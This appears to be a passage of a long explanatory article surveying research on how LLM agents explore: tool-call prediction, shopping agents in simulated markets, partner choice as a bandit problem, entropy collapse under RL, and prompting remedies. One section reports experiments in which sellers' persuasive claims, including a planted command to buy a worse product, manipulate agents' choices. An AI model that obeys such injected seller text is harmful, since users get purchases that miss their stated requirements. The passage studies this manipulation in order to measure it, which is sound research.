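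An agent can follow predictable sequences and still explore enough. Looking around after entering a new room gathers information, and many tasks have a natural order. Requests are often repetitive too, and an agent that keeps handling the same few loses little by reusing a sequence that works. In one sample of Alibaba's traffic, Li, Song and colleagues sorted requests into 224 groups by purpose, and the ten largest groups accounted for 80% of the traffic.

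AutoTool uses this regularity to save money. It records which tools have followed which, and when the next tool seems predictable, it runs that tool without querying the language model. Automatic tool calls can make up at most 30% of all actions, and two never occur in a row. Across three benchmarks, AutoTool reduced the number of calls to the language model by about 15% to 25%, usually with little change in how much of each task the agent completed.

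The automatic step can only pick a tool that has followed the current sequence before, and successful calls make the same choice more likely next time. The agent therefore depends on the language model's own choices to discover better sequences, which is one reason to limit the number of automatic steps.

The largest change in performance came on AlfWorld, a simulation of household tasks, where the average share of a task completed rose from 39% to 53%. Jia and Li attribute this gain mainly to an extra rule that, after several failed actions in a row, made the agent check which tools were available. In a second setup, which used a different kind of agent and lacked that rule, automatic calls lowered the share from 48% to 45%.

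## Choosing among sellers, products and partner agents

A shopping agent has much the same problem as an agent with thousands of tools, except that sellers write their own descriptions and earn money when the agent picks them. In experiments with models from 2024 and 2025, agents often chose well among a few suitable sellers. They did worse with long lists of search results, usually accepted the first offer, and gave great weight to ratings and claims of popularity. Agents that delegate work to other agents also tend to settle on one partner early, sometimes the worse one.

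### What shopping agents can do

Muse, Meta's personal agent, launched in the United States in September 2026. It can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can pay with a single-use card number and checks with the user before making a purchase. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, look for a better deal when an internet bill rises and watch for apartments that fit a budget, according to the company's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. If a television goes on sale after the user buys it, a Dot can request a refund of the difference once the user approves.

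Sataua (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* that most consumers do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Asking for approval protects users from purchases they can see are bad, but it helps much less when the agent's search is too narrow, because users can't see a better offer from a seller the agent never contacted.

Some sellers also block agents. Shopify has opened the stores on its platform to Muse, but Amazon blocks Muse from its retail site (Albu, 2026, *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*), so Muse can't buy there however much it explores.

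### A simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project mainly from Microsoft, describes a market in which language models act for both customers and businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent writes a search query and gets back a list of business names and descriptions. It then messages some of the businesses to ask about prices and extras. Their agents reply and can send an order proposal, which lists items and prices. The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it.

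The value of a purchase to the customer is

$$U = V \times F - P$$

where *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. *V* is what a fully suitable purchase is worth to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas and live music, and the plate costs $11 on average. A suitable purchase is then worth $22. Paying $10 at a restaurant with live music gives the customer a gain of $12, while paying $9 at one without it gives a loss of $9. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all completed purchases.

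With an ordinary keyword search, commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat two simple rules. One rule picked a random business with the right items, and the other picked the cheapest of those businesses without checking the extras. When each agent instead received the three businesses that best matched its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose well enough to come close to the highest possible welfare.

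### More search results, worse purchases

Agents did worse when they saw more search results. In the larger restaurant market, consumer welfare with GPT-4o was 4.3% lower with 100 results than with 3, the smallest decline of any model. As the number of results increased, welfare fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 44% with GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning.

These figures measure the decline in total welfare, which can be larger than the share of customers who got the wrong meal. If everyone pays the average price, an unsuitable meal turns a gain into an equally large loss. In a market where every customer was satisfied at first, total welfare would then fall by 65.4% if about a third of them bought unsuitable meals.

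Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but models that contacted more businesses did not tend to get better results. Bansal and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 predicts well which businesses are worth contacting, while seeing more businesses confuses GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which then contact fewer of the best ones. If so, those two models fail mainly when choosing which businesses to contact.

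The market's design also makes long lists less useful than they might be elsewhere. It has three businesses per customer, each designed around one customer's order, so nearly all the restaurants in a list of 100 were designed for other customers. Contacting only a few restaurants was sensible, provided they suited the customer's order.

The decline may be due to a combination of the agents' weaknesses and the researchers' own design decisions, the researchers suspect, and they caution that it may not be inherent to markets of this kind. Conversations with many unsuitable businesses fill up the model's context and make the first offers more likely to be poor, which matters a great deal if the agent tends to accept early offers.

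### Accepting the first offer

In a test of whether the order of offers matters, agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. The preference was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. That 4.5-fold advantage is well below the 10-fold to 30-fold advantage that the paper reports for businesses that respond first.

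The order of the search results mattered much less. When three identical businesses appeared in a list, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the business in each position about equally often. This may mean that the models can compare options that arrive together but tend not to wait for later ones.

Accepting the first offer isn't always a mistake. If the three proposals were as alike as the three businesses in the list, taking the first one saved the customer time and lost them nothing. The acceptance rates show that agents rarely wait, but they don't measure how much customers lose as a result. With the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than a rule that picked at random among fully suitable ones, so they seem to have considered price to some extent. The loss would probably be greater where good sellers are slow to reply, for example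 if the best contractor studies a request before quoting a price.

### Ratings, prices and persuasive claims

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested what sways an agent choosing between only two products. Its software, ABxLab, changes the pages of a test web shop before the agent sees them. The agent starts with two similar products open in separate tabs and has to add one to the cart. In some trials, ABxLab adds a sentence below one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" The researchers tested 17 models on 50 product pairs with ten different sentences, and gave 30 people the same choices.

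These are some of the effects on the chance of choosing a product, in percentage points:

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, ratings equal | Added sentence | Added sentence, ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 81.2 | 12.4 | 55.5 | 8.5 | 38.5 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | 53.1 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
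| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | – | 9.9 | – |

An effect of about 80 points for ratings means the model picks the higher-rated product roughly 90% of the time and the other one 10%. For people, only the effect of the added sentence was statistically significant.

Many of the models seem to compare products one feature at a time, first by rating, then by price if the ratings are equal, and then by whatever else distinguishes them. For GPT-5, the added sentence had four times as much effect when ratings and prices were equal. The size of a difference mattered little. In a separate test, even doubling the price usually had only a modest effect, and Cherep and colleagues conclude that small differences are enough to trigger a nearly all-or-nothing response. The smallest OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, almost always chose the product it viewed first, regardless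 of these features.

Cherep and colleagues call these responses biases, but choosing a cheaper or better-rated product is hardly a mistake when the user has given no other instructions. Some of the added sentences also describe real advantages, such as free shipping or a second item for free. If two products have the same rating and price, a claim of popularity is a reasonable tiebreaker. The results show that the models' choices are easy to predict and influence, but not that users end up with worse products.

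Stating the user's preferences greatly changed the models' choices. When the researchers told six of the models that the user distrusts expert recommendations, the added sentences had almost no effect. But the models also tended to ignore everything except the stated preference. An agent shopping for someone "on a tight budget" might therefore buy the cheapest product even if a far better one costs only slightly more.

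### Popular but unsuitable products

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, used a test with right answers. The model had to pick the best of five options. In the shopping version, one product met all of the user's requirements and each of the other four missed exactly one. The researchers then added a claim to one of the four, such as high sales last month or a famous brand name. The table shows the percentage of right choices before and after:

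| Added to a worse product | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sales | 86.5 → 62.5 | 84.0 → 55.5 | 86.0 → 66.5 | 89.5 → 71.0 |
| Famous brand | 86.5 → 76.5 | 93.5 → 84.5 | 86.0 → 77.5 | 89.5 → 84.0 |
| Flash sale | 86.5 → 84.0 | 72.0 → 72.5 | 86.0 → 68.0 | 89.5 → 90.0 |
| Command to buy it | 86.5 → 40.5 | 92.5 → 97.0 | 86.0 → 77.5 | 89.5 → 88.0 |

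High sales misled all four models, while the flash sale misled only GPT-4o. Differences of a few points mean little, because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy before any claim ranges from 72.0% to 93.5% in the table, even though the task was the same each time.

The misleading claims lowered accuracy only when the options were close. In a hiring version of the test, the best candidate met three criteria. A false recommendation lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 85% to 73.5% when the other candidates met two of the three, but accuracy stayed at about 99% when they met only one. In the shopping test, warning GPT-4o about misleading claims cut the drop in accuracy caused by claims of high sales from 19.5 to 8.5 points.

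A clear goal may offer similar protection. In the simulated restaurant market, GPT-4.1 mostly resisted fake awards and invented reviews, but in ABxLab, an added sentence shifted its choices by 57 points when ratings and prices were equal. The market agents had instructions to find a specific order at the lowest price, so a slogan had less influence on their decision.

### How a claim can replace a comparison

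A claim such as "best seller" raises the agent's estimate of a product's value. This can move the product ahead of others the agent is already comparing, as in both of these experiments. It could also end the search before the agent finds anything to compare the product with.

Suppose that each new seller's offer is worth between 0 and 10 to the user, with every value equally likely, and that checking one more seller costs 0.5 in time and computation. If the best offer so far is worth *x*, the expected improvement from one more check is

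$$\frac{(10 - x)^2}{20}$$

This is more than 0.5 only if *x* is below about 6.8. With an unlimited supply of sellers, the best policy is to accept the first offer worth at least that much, which leaves the user with 6.8 on average after search costs. Suppose a best-seller label makes an offer worth 5 look like one worth 7. The agent stops searching, and the user gets 1.8 less than further search would have given on average.

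If the offer really is worth 7, the label does no harm and the agent is right to stop. An honest label summarizes comparisons that other people have made, so it can save the agent from repeating them. But trusting the label is risky because a seller can easily write "best seller" on any product.

The idea that labels end searches is a conjecture. ABxLab and the test with five options measured only how claims affect a choice among products already in front of the agent. Agents in the simulated market stopped early even without persuasive claims.

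### Choosing a partner agent

An agent that delegates work has to learn which other agents are reliable, and their descriptions may not help. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to a two-armed bandit problem. In each of 50 rounds, a model handed an arithmetic question to one of two peers. One peer answered correctly with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5. The prompt listed each peer's record and included a note that a peer with very few attempts might be underexplored.

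Over 30 runs, UCB mostly favored the better peer but kept trying the other. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to choose one peer in nearly all 50 rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. They usually committed within the first few rounds, though GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two.

With peers this similar, the mistake has a small effect, since always choosing the worse one lowers the expected number of correct answers from 30 to 25. The models also settled on one peer when both were equally good, which did no harm. The failure was more serious when one peer was right 10% of the time and the other 50%. In many runs, Qwen still gave nearly all the questions to the worse peer, which would lower the expected number of correct answers from 25 to about 5.

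To find the cause, Choi and colleagues gave Qwen different amounts of help in choosing between two peers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%. In 50% of runs without help, Qwen chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds. Writing the UCB formula into the prompt lowered this to 23.3%, and supplying scores from an outside calculator lowered it to zero. Unlike Gemma2 27B, Qwen followed the scores once it had them. Its difficulty seems to have been coming up with the strategy and doing the arithmetic.

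In a larger experiment, ten copies of Qwen each held a different passage, and only two passages contained the evidence for a given question. Each agent could consult one peer in each of five rounds. The researchers shuffled the passages for every question, so a peer's past success was little indication of whether it had the evidence this time. Even so, agents told to balance exploration and exploitation kept returning to the same peer and did worse than agents that chose at random.

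GPT-5 did something similar in a group of four different models that answered difficult science questions. It chose Qwen2.5-7B as its partner in 294 of 297 rounds. Its results improved when a variant of UCB chose the partner instead, even though GPT-5 was the strongest model in the group.

### Many agents with the same favorites

When many people use the same agent, its habits could affect whole markets. Settling early does not by itself concentrate purchases on a few sellers. Suppose 1,000 agents each choose between two equally good sellers and stay with whichever one first gives a good result. Luck differs from one agent to the next, so each seller ends up with about 500 customers. If one seller is worse, it keeps more customers than it would if the agents explored more.

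Purchases concentrate when agents share a reason for their first choice, such as a rating, a familiar brand or a preference from training. If the effects in ABxLab carried over to a market with two similar products, the lower-rated one would get about 47% of purchases from people but only 9% from agents that behaved like o4-mini. These figures are projected from choices between two products in a test shop, and Cherep and colleagues warn against treating their results as direct predictions of market behavior.

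Cherep and colleagues cite a field experiment at the online furniture store Wayfair, where an extra half star raised a product's sales by about 5%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the ABxLab effects, but it suggests that human shoppers don't treat small rating differences as decisive.

Concentrating purchases on a favorite seller is good for customers if that seller is better. But ratings are often a poor measure of objective quality, and a seller that few agents try gets few new ratings that could correct poor early ones. Customers could then almost entirely abandon the better of two sellers, as greedy players do with the better option in the bandit problems that Banihashem and colleagues studied. Whether shopping agents cause the same failure depends on how much they rely on shared ratings.

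Bansal and colleagues also expect that the preference for first offers would let businesses gain more from answering quickly than from improving their products. This too is a conjecture, because the businesses in their market did not adapt and customers did not return. The bias would concentrate purchases only if the same seller were usually the fastest. If response times varied at random, it would spread purchases among sellers largely regardless of quality.

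Other factors work against concentration. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick responded very differently to the same added sentences, so a market with several kinds of agent would not concentrate on a single favorite. Users also have different needs, and ABxLab's agents changed their choices sharply when they were told what the user wanted. A seller that agents rarely choose can cut its price, and most of the models responded to lower prices, at least when ratings were equal.

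## How training narrows or widens exploration

Training largely determines which tools, sellers and repairs an agent favors. Learning to predict text makes common actions likely, preference training gives more weight to what raters like, and reinforcement learning (RL) raises the probability of actions that earned a reward. Each stage can narrow the range of actions a model tries. RL often makes the outputs of small open models less varied, but researchers dispute whether it also teaches models solutions they could not have found before. Rewarding exploration directly can make trained agents explore more widely.

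### One bug, three stages of training

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible actions:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

It is zero when one action is certain and 2 bits when four actions are equally likely.

Suppose that when programmers in a model's training data meet a certain error, they edit the function named in the message 60% of the time, check the input data 30% of the time and replace a library 10% of the time. A model predicts this text best when its probabilities match these frequencies, which gives them an entropy of 1.30 bits. Text prediction by itself therefore need not make the model narrower than its data.

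Suppose raters like answers that edit the function, and preference training makes that repair ten times as likely relative to the others. The probability of that repair, already the favorite, rises to 94%. This is the tilted distribution again, with the raters' approval as the value.

RL then rewards repairs that work. Say that editing the function works half the time, while the model is still clumsy at the other two repairs and rarely completes them, although with practice they would nearly always work. If each update doubles the odds of the repair with the higher average reward, the favorite soon crowds out the rest:

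| Stage | Probability of the favorite | Chance that eight attempts include another repair | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | 60% | 98% | 1.30 |
| Preference training | 94% | 40% | 0.39 |
| 3 RL updates | 99.2% | 6% | 0.08 |
| 6 RL updates | 99.9% | 0.8% | 0.01 |
| 10 RL updates | 99.99% | 0.05% | 0.001 |

After six updates with eight attempts each, the model would try another repair only about once in 120 updates, so it would never get the practice it needs for the better repairs to succeed. Real updates are noisier and vary in size, but they create the same feedback loop that keeps a greedy player on a mediocre arm in a bandit problem.

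### Variety after preference training

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. One model in each pair had preference training, based on human ratings in one pair and AI ratings in the other four. The other model had usually had instruction tuning but not preference training, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of preference training.

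In one test, each model gave the color it most associated with each of 199 words, twice for each of 150 simulated people. The researchers measured how much the answers differed between "people" beyond the variation within one person's two answers. Real people scored 15.82, and every model scored much lower. Preference training lowered the score by about another 0.5 on average. In a second test, models judged which animals or politicians are most alike. Here, preference training lowered the estimated probability that a simulated population held more than one concept of the same thing by about eight percentage points.

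The Gemma models were a partial exception, and two of the five counterparts gave too many invalid color answers to use. The models are also small and old, and associating colors with words is very different from choosing an action. The study supports the idea that preference training reduces variety, but in the color test that loss was small compared with the gap between all the models and people.

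### Entropy collapse

In RL on math and coding problems, a model typically writes several attempts at each problem and a program scores them. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for all attempts at that problem. Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in this way. Without countermeasures, entropy fell close to zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. The last two-thirds of training added less than 7% of the gain. Accuracy *R* closely followed the formula

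$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data. Once entropy reaches zero, accuracy can rise no further than *b* − *a*. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 to within about one percentage point.

Rewarding an action can lower or raise entropy, depending on how likely the action already was. With two options, raising a common action's probability from 80% to 95% cuts entropy from 0.72 to 0.29 bits, but raising a rare action's probability from 5% to 20% increases entropy from 0.29 to 0.72 bits. Entropy falls during training because the attempts that earn rewards are mostly ones the model already considered likely. Cui and colleagues found that this tendency weakened as training went on but persisted throughout.

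RL can raise reward without sacrificing entropy, although some researchers describe it as trading one for the other. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter math model with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Accuracy on a difficult math contest kept rising and ended higher than in an ordinary run, where entropy collapsed and accuracy soon leveled off.

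The ordinary training run also made the model overconfident. It assigned higher probabilities to both its right and wrong answers, and the difference between those probabilities shrank. An agent trained this way may be worse at recognizing when to look for an alternative.

A stabilizing rule in the algorithm contributes to the collapse in entropy. It usually stops reinforcing a token once the token's probability has risen by 20% relative to its earlier value. A token at 80% can therefore rise to 96% before the rule applies, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit from 20% to 28%, entropy increased instead of collapsing. More varied training problems also slowed the decline.

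Higher entropy isn't always better. Across seven benchmarks, its correlation with average accuracy ranged from −0.89 for coding to 0.63 for following instructions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. The guide also describes the opposite problem, in which entropy explodes and the model explores incoherently.

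### Does RL add solutions or concentrate on old ones?

Entropy collapse would matter less if RL also taught models new solutions. Researchers usually test for this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Across the two problems, the trained model is right in 45% of attempts, compared with 6% for the base model. With 256 attempts at each problem, though, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

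*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions on math, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one math benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On another benchmark, the base model produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems that it rarely solved, so lucky guesses don't explain its results.

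Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 RL-trained models with the reasoning models they started from. When the starting model often ran out of tokens before answering, most of the change came from whether the trained model finished in time. Trained models whose starting models had enough tokens mainly gave correct answers more consistently. Counting a problem as solved if at least one of eight tries was correct, the problems a trained model newly solved, net of those it no longer solved, contributed at most 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, 3.5% held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

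The evidence for new solutions comes mostly from agents that search for information over many steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a small Qwen model to answer questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, such as a question about the nationality of a film's director. With 64 attempts per question, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 questions and the base model solved 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the base model did not, and failed one that the base model solved.

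That is weak evidence, because a split at least as lopsided as five to one would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. On math problems that were not part of the training, three changed in each direction. The comparison with a model trained to imitate expert searches gives stronger evidence. The RL agent solved nine questions that the imitator could not, and the imitator solved only one that the RL agent could not. Zhai and colleagues also found that RL mostly improved how the agent used the information it retrieved, not what it searched for, so even a real gain might not mean wider exploration.

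*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect. After three rounds of RL, a search agent's best result in two attempts was better than the base model's best in sixteen. In a related experiment, the trained model could at least partly solve 37% of the questions that the base model had failed sixteen times, although the training had excluded those questions. But sixteen attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a question. A model that succeeds 2% of the time will fail sixteen times in a row 72% of the time. In Yue and colleagues' tests, base models often needed many more attempts than that to catch up with the trained models.

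Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises each step to 90%, the model completes the task 12% of the time. RL has only made familiar steps more reliable, but for practical purposes the solution is new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates new abilities in much this way, by improving smaller tasks the model can already solve.

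But RL couldn't start with that 20-step task, because the model would almost never earn a reward. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) demonstrated this problem with three small models. Some versions could perform every step reliably but still failed to learn to combine the steps, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples of the combination made success possible, and RL then made it substantially more likely.

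The effect of RL also depends on what the model was trained on beforehand. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that when a model had first been trained on solutions to the same questions, RL improved its results on single attempts but not over many attempts. RL applied directly to the base model improved both its single attempts and its chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts.

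For math problems with one checkable answer, RL mainly makes models better at finding solutions they already found occasionally. On long tasks, it can probably produce new solutions if the model sometimes succeeds at the start of training. All of this evidence comes from open models, most with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and it doesn't settle what much longer training does for frontier models.

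### Higher average reward, more abandoned arms

Bandit problems make the effect on exploration easier to see, because researchers know which option is best. In *When Greedy Wins*, Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters trained on problems with five arms and 50 rounds. The main tests used new problems with 300 rounds. There were four kinds of training:

- RL with the arm's own reward, which varies at random
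- RL with a reward for how good the chosen arm is on average, which removes that randomness
- RL with a reward of 1 for making the same choice as UCB and 0 otherwise
- supervised training on written examples of UCB's calculations

These results are for the larger model over 64 runs. A suffix failure here means that the agent never chose the best arm in the second half of a run.

| Player | Average reward | Rounds on the best arm | Suffix failures |
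|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63% | 0% |
| RL, arm's own reward | 1.01 | 80% | 4.7% |
| RL, arm's average reward | 1.01 | 81% | 6.2% |
| RL, matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 9.4% |
| Supervised examples of UCB | 1.05 | 81% | 6.2% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 4.7% |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 72% | 25.0% |

All four kinds of training raised the average reward, but each also led a few runs to abandon the best arm. This happened in three to six runs out of 64, compared with three for UCB and none for the untrained model. UCB may have failed because the bonus for uncertainty in this version was only about a third as large as in the standard formula.

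Average results hide how much the trained agents varied between runs. The untrained model chose the best arm at a moderate rate in most runs, while the trained agents chose it in nearly every round of some runs and hardly ever in others. Suppose one agent chooses the best arm in 63% of rounds in every run, while another chooses it in 95% of rounds in 85% of runs and never in the rest. If each run has 300 rounds and each wrong choice loses one unit of reward, the first agent loses 111 units per run and the second loses 58 on average. The second agent looks almost twice as good, although it fails completely in about one run in seven.

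A longer test could reverse the ranking. The untrained model was still improving, choosing the best arm in 45% of the first 50 rounds and 63% of all 300. A run in which the agent has abandoned the best arm has little chance to improve. The agent with the better average may still be the right choice for a company that handles thousands of short, independent tasks, but it is a worse choice for one long project.

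The agent rewarded for matching UCB had the highest share of failures because it learned a flawed version of the rule. In standard UCB, an arm's bonus grows with each round the player doesn't try it, so the player eventually returns to it. The agent's reasoning usually contained a formula in which the bonus depended only on how often it had tried that arm. For an arm tried once, the bonus in this study's UCB rises from about 0.76 in round 10 to 1.19 in round 300, while the bonus in the agent's version, with the same constant, stays at 0.42.

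The paper's explanation is that UCB itself chooses the best-looking arm most of the time once it has gathered some evidence. An agent that copies those easy choices but neglects the occasional exploratory one therefore still earns most of the reward.

Training can also widen exploration when a model starts out too narrow. For example, Schmied and colleagues' smallest Gemma model tried more arms after RL. The untrained Qwen model instead exploited too little, choosing the best-looking arm in only 49% of its first 50 rounds. Training taught it to exploit more, though it sometimes did so too soon.

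### Reasoning before acting

In their AAAI paper, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, studied how written reasoning affects RL in AlfWorld, the household simulation, and WebShop, a simulated online store. They measured action entropy, the average entropy of the tokens in the action alone, and found it was lower when the agent reasoned first. They call this exploration contraction. These are the success rates on AlfWorld, in percent, with and without reasoning:

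| Model and training | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no further training | 45.0 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, supervised | 39.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, RL | 72.8 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL | 77.6 | 86.8 |

The RL rows use GRPO, a common algorithm that compares attempts within a group. With PPO, an older algorithm, removing reasoning made less difference and sometimes made results worse.

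Their remedy, ActRe, trains the agent in two stages. In the first, the agent chooses an action and then writes a justification for it, with a higher temperature for the tokens that determine the action. In the second, it follows the normal order and reasons before acting. ActRe raised AlfWorld success from 73% to 83% for the smaller model and from 78% to 86% for the larger one. Without the first stage, the smaller model stayed at 73%.

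But removing the reasoning worked just as well on AlfWorld, at 84% and 87%. ActRe's advantage is that the final agent still reasons, which Zhang and Zhang say helps with unfamiliar tasks.

These results may be compatible with the finding that untrained Gemma models tried more of the bandit arms when they reasoned in writing. Zhang and Zhang measured the entropy of an action after the model had written a particular reasoning trace, which doesn't capture variation between traces. Suppose an agent is equally likely to write any of ten traces, each of which leads with certainty to a different room. Its action entropy is zero after it writes any one trace, but 3.3 bits across all ten.

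Entropy at a single step also doesn't measure deliberate exploration. An agent that records which arms it has tried and always picks the next one on the list tries every arm, even though its entropy at each step is zero. Reasoning can help an untrained model do this because the model can use it to work out which arms are missing from its history.

RL may then remove the variety that reasoning adds to an agent's actions. If training makes the reasoning traces more alike, or leads different traces to the same action, reasoning only makes the agent more certain. Zhang and Zhang describe the second possibility, but they did not measure the variety of actions across many traces, so it isn't clear how much exploration their agents lost.

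### Training agents to look around

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured exploration without using entropy. They put agents into three text environments, including AlfWorld, for up to 100 steps with no task except to learn about their surroundings. For each environment, they had a list of checkpoints, such as places to reach, important objects and things the agent could do with them. Checkpoint coverage is the share of that list the agent discovers. These are the averages across the environments:

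| Model | Before RL on tasks | After RL on tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | – |

RL that rewarded only completed tasks cut coverage by about a third or more. Much of the drop for Qwen2.5-7B came from stopping early, after an average of 7 to 12 steps, compared with 37 to 63 before training. Training on tasks rewards an agent for finishing, and this one seems to have kept that habit in a test that gave it no task to finish. In AlfWorld, however, Qwen3-4B took more steps after training but found slightly less.

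The researchers then tested whether exploration was useful by having each agent explore and write a summary, which an untrained Qwen3-4B used to attempt tasks. Summaries from Claude Opus 4.5 raised Qwen's success rate by 8.6 percentage points, and those from GPT-4.1 raised it by 2.0. Summaries from all the smaller models lowered it slightly, so exploring briefly and carelessly can be worse than not exploring at all.

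To train better explorers, Ye and colleagues mixed two kinds of practice. In five out of six training runs, the agent had a task and earned a reward for completing it. In the sixth it had no task, and its reward was its checkpoint coverage. The table shows average success rates on tasks, in percent, when agents started immediately and when they explored first:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, immediately | Exploring first | Qwen3-4B, immediately | Exploring first |
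|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 24.2 | 23.4 | 21.2 |
| Tasks only | 68.4 | 67.4 | 73.9 | 73.5 |
| Exploration only | 39.0 | 43.1 | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| Both | 70.9 | 73.1 | 77.2 | 79.5 |

Agents trained only on exploration did much worse than agents trained only on tasks, so the gain comes from combining the two. The combination added about three percentage points when agents started tasks immediately. Exploring first added another two, but required extra steps before each task.

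The combined training also changed how agents failed. In failed runs, agents with only task training repeated actions 63% of the time and never recovered from an error. With both kinds of training, repetition fell to 25% and the recovery rate rose to 20%. These agents also performed better when the researchers moved objects or changed what an action required.

Claude Opus 4.5's score shows that a post-trained model can explore broadly, although the study does not show how Anthropic achieved this. Rewarding coverage during training requires a list of what there is to find. Researchers can compile such a list for a simulated household, but for a large program or the open web they would need another way to recognize a useful discovery.

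## Making agents explore: prompts, search procedures and the cost of trying

Most developers can't retrain the model in their agent, but they can change its prompt, give it better information or let a program make part of the choice. Prompts that request several options at once produce more varied text, though not always better actions. Programs that record what an agent has tried and choose what it tries next can help more than prompts do, as long as there is a way to score the results. Failed attempts in live use cost money and can do lasting damage, so an agent may be right to explore much less in live use than in a test.

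### Telling the model to explore

The easiest remedy is a clearer instruction. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) gave bandit problems to four older models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, with two versions of the goal. The first was to maximize reward by pulling the arm with the highest chance of success, and the second was to do so by "finding out" which arm that was. Models given the first wording often settled early on a worse arm, and the second wording led to clearly better exploration. With it, GPT-4 kept up with standard algorithms when two arms' chances of success differed by at least 0.4, but not when they differed by 0.2.

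Instructions did less in tasks with many steps. Sasso and colleagues hid a reward in a grid of 25 cells and told the models to use their record of visited cells to plan the next move. This helped, but the models still often returned to cells they had searched. In a text game about cooking, Gurjar and colleagues found that a prompt encouraging exploration lowered the scores of three of four models. Such a prompt makes the model try new actions but doesn't help it work out which ones are worth trying.

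### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Prompts can also change how the model proposes options. After post-training, models tend to give a few familiar answers again and again, which researchers call mode collapse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this to the people who rate answers for preference training. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read, so the reward a model learns from may combine an answer's real quality with how typical it is:

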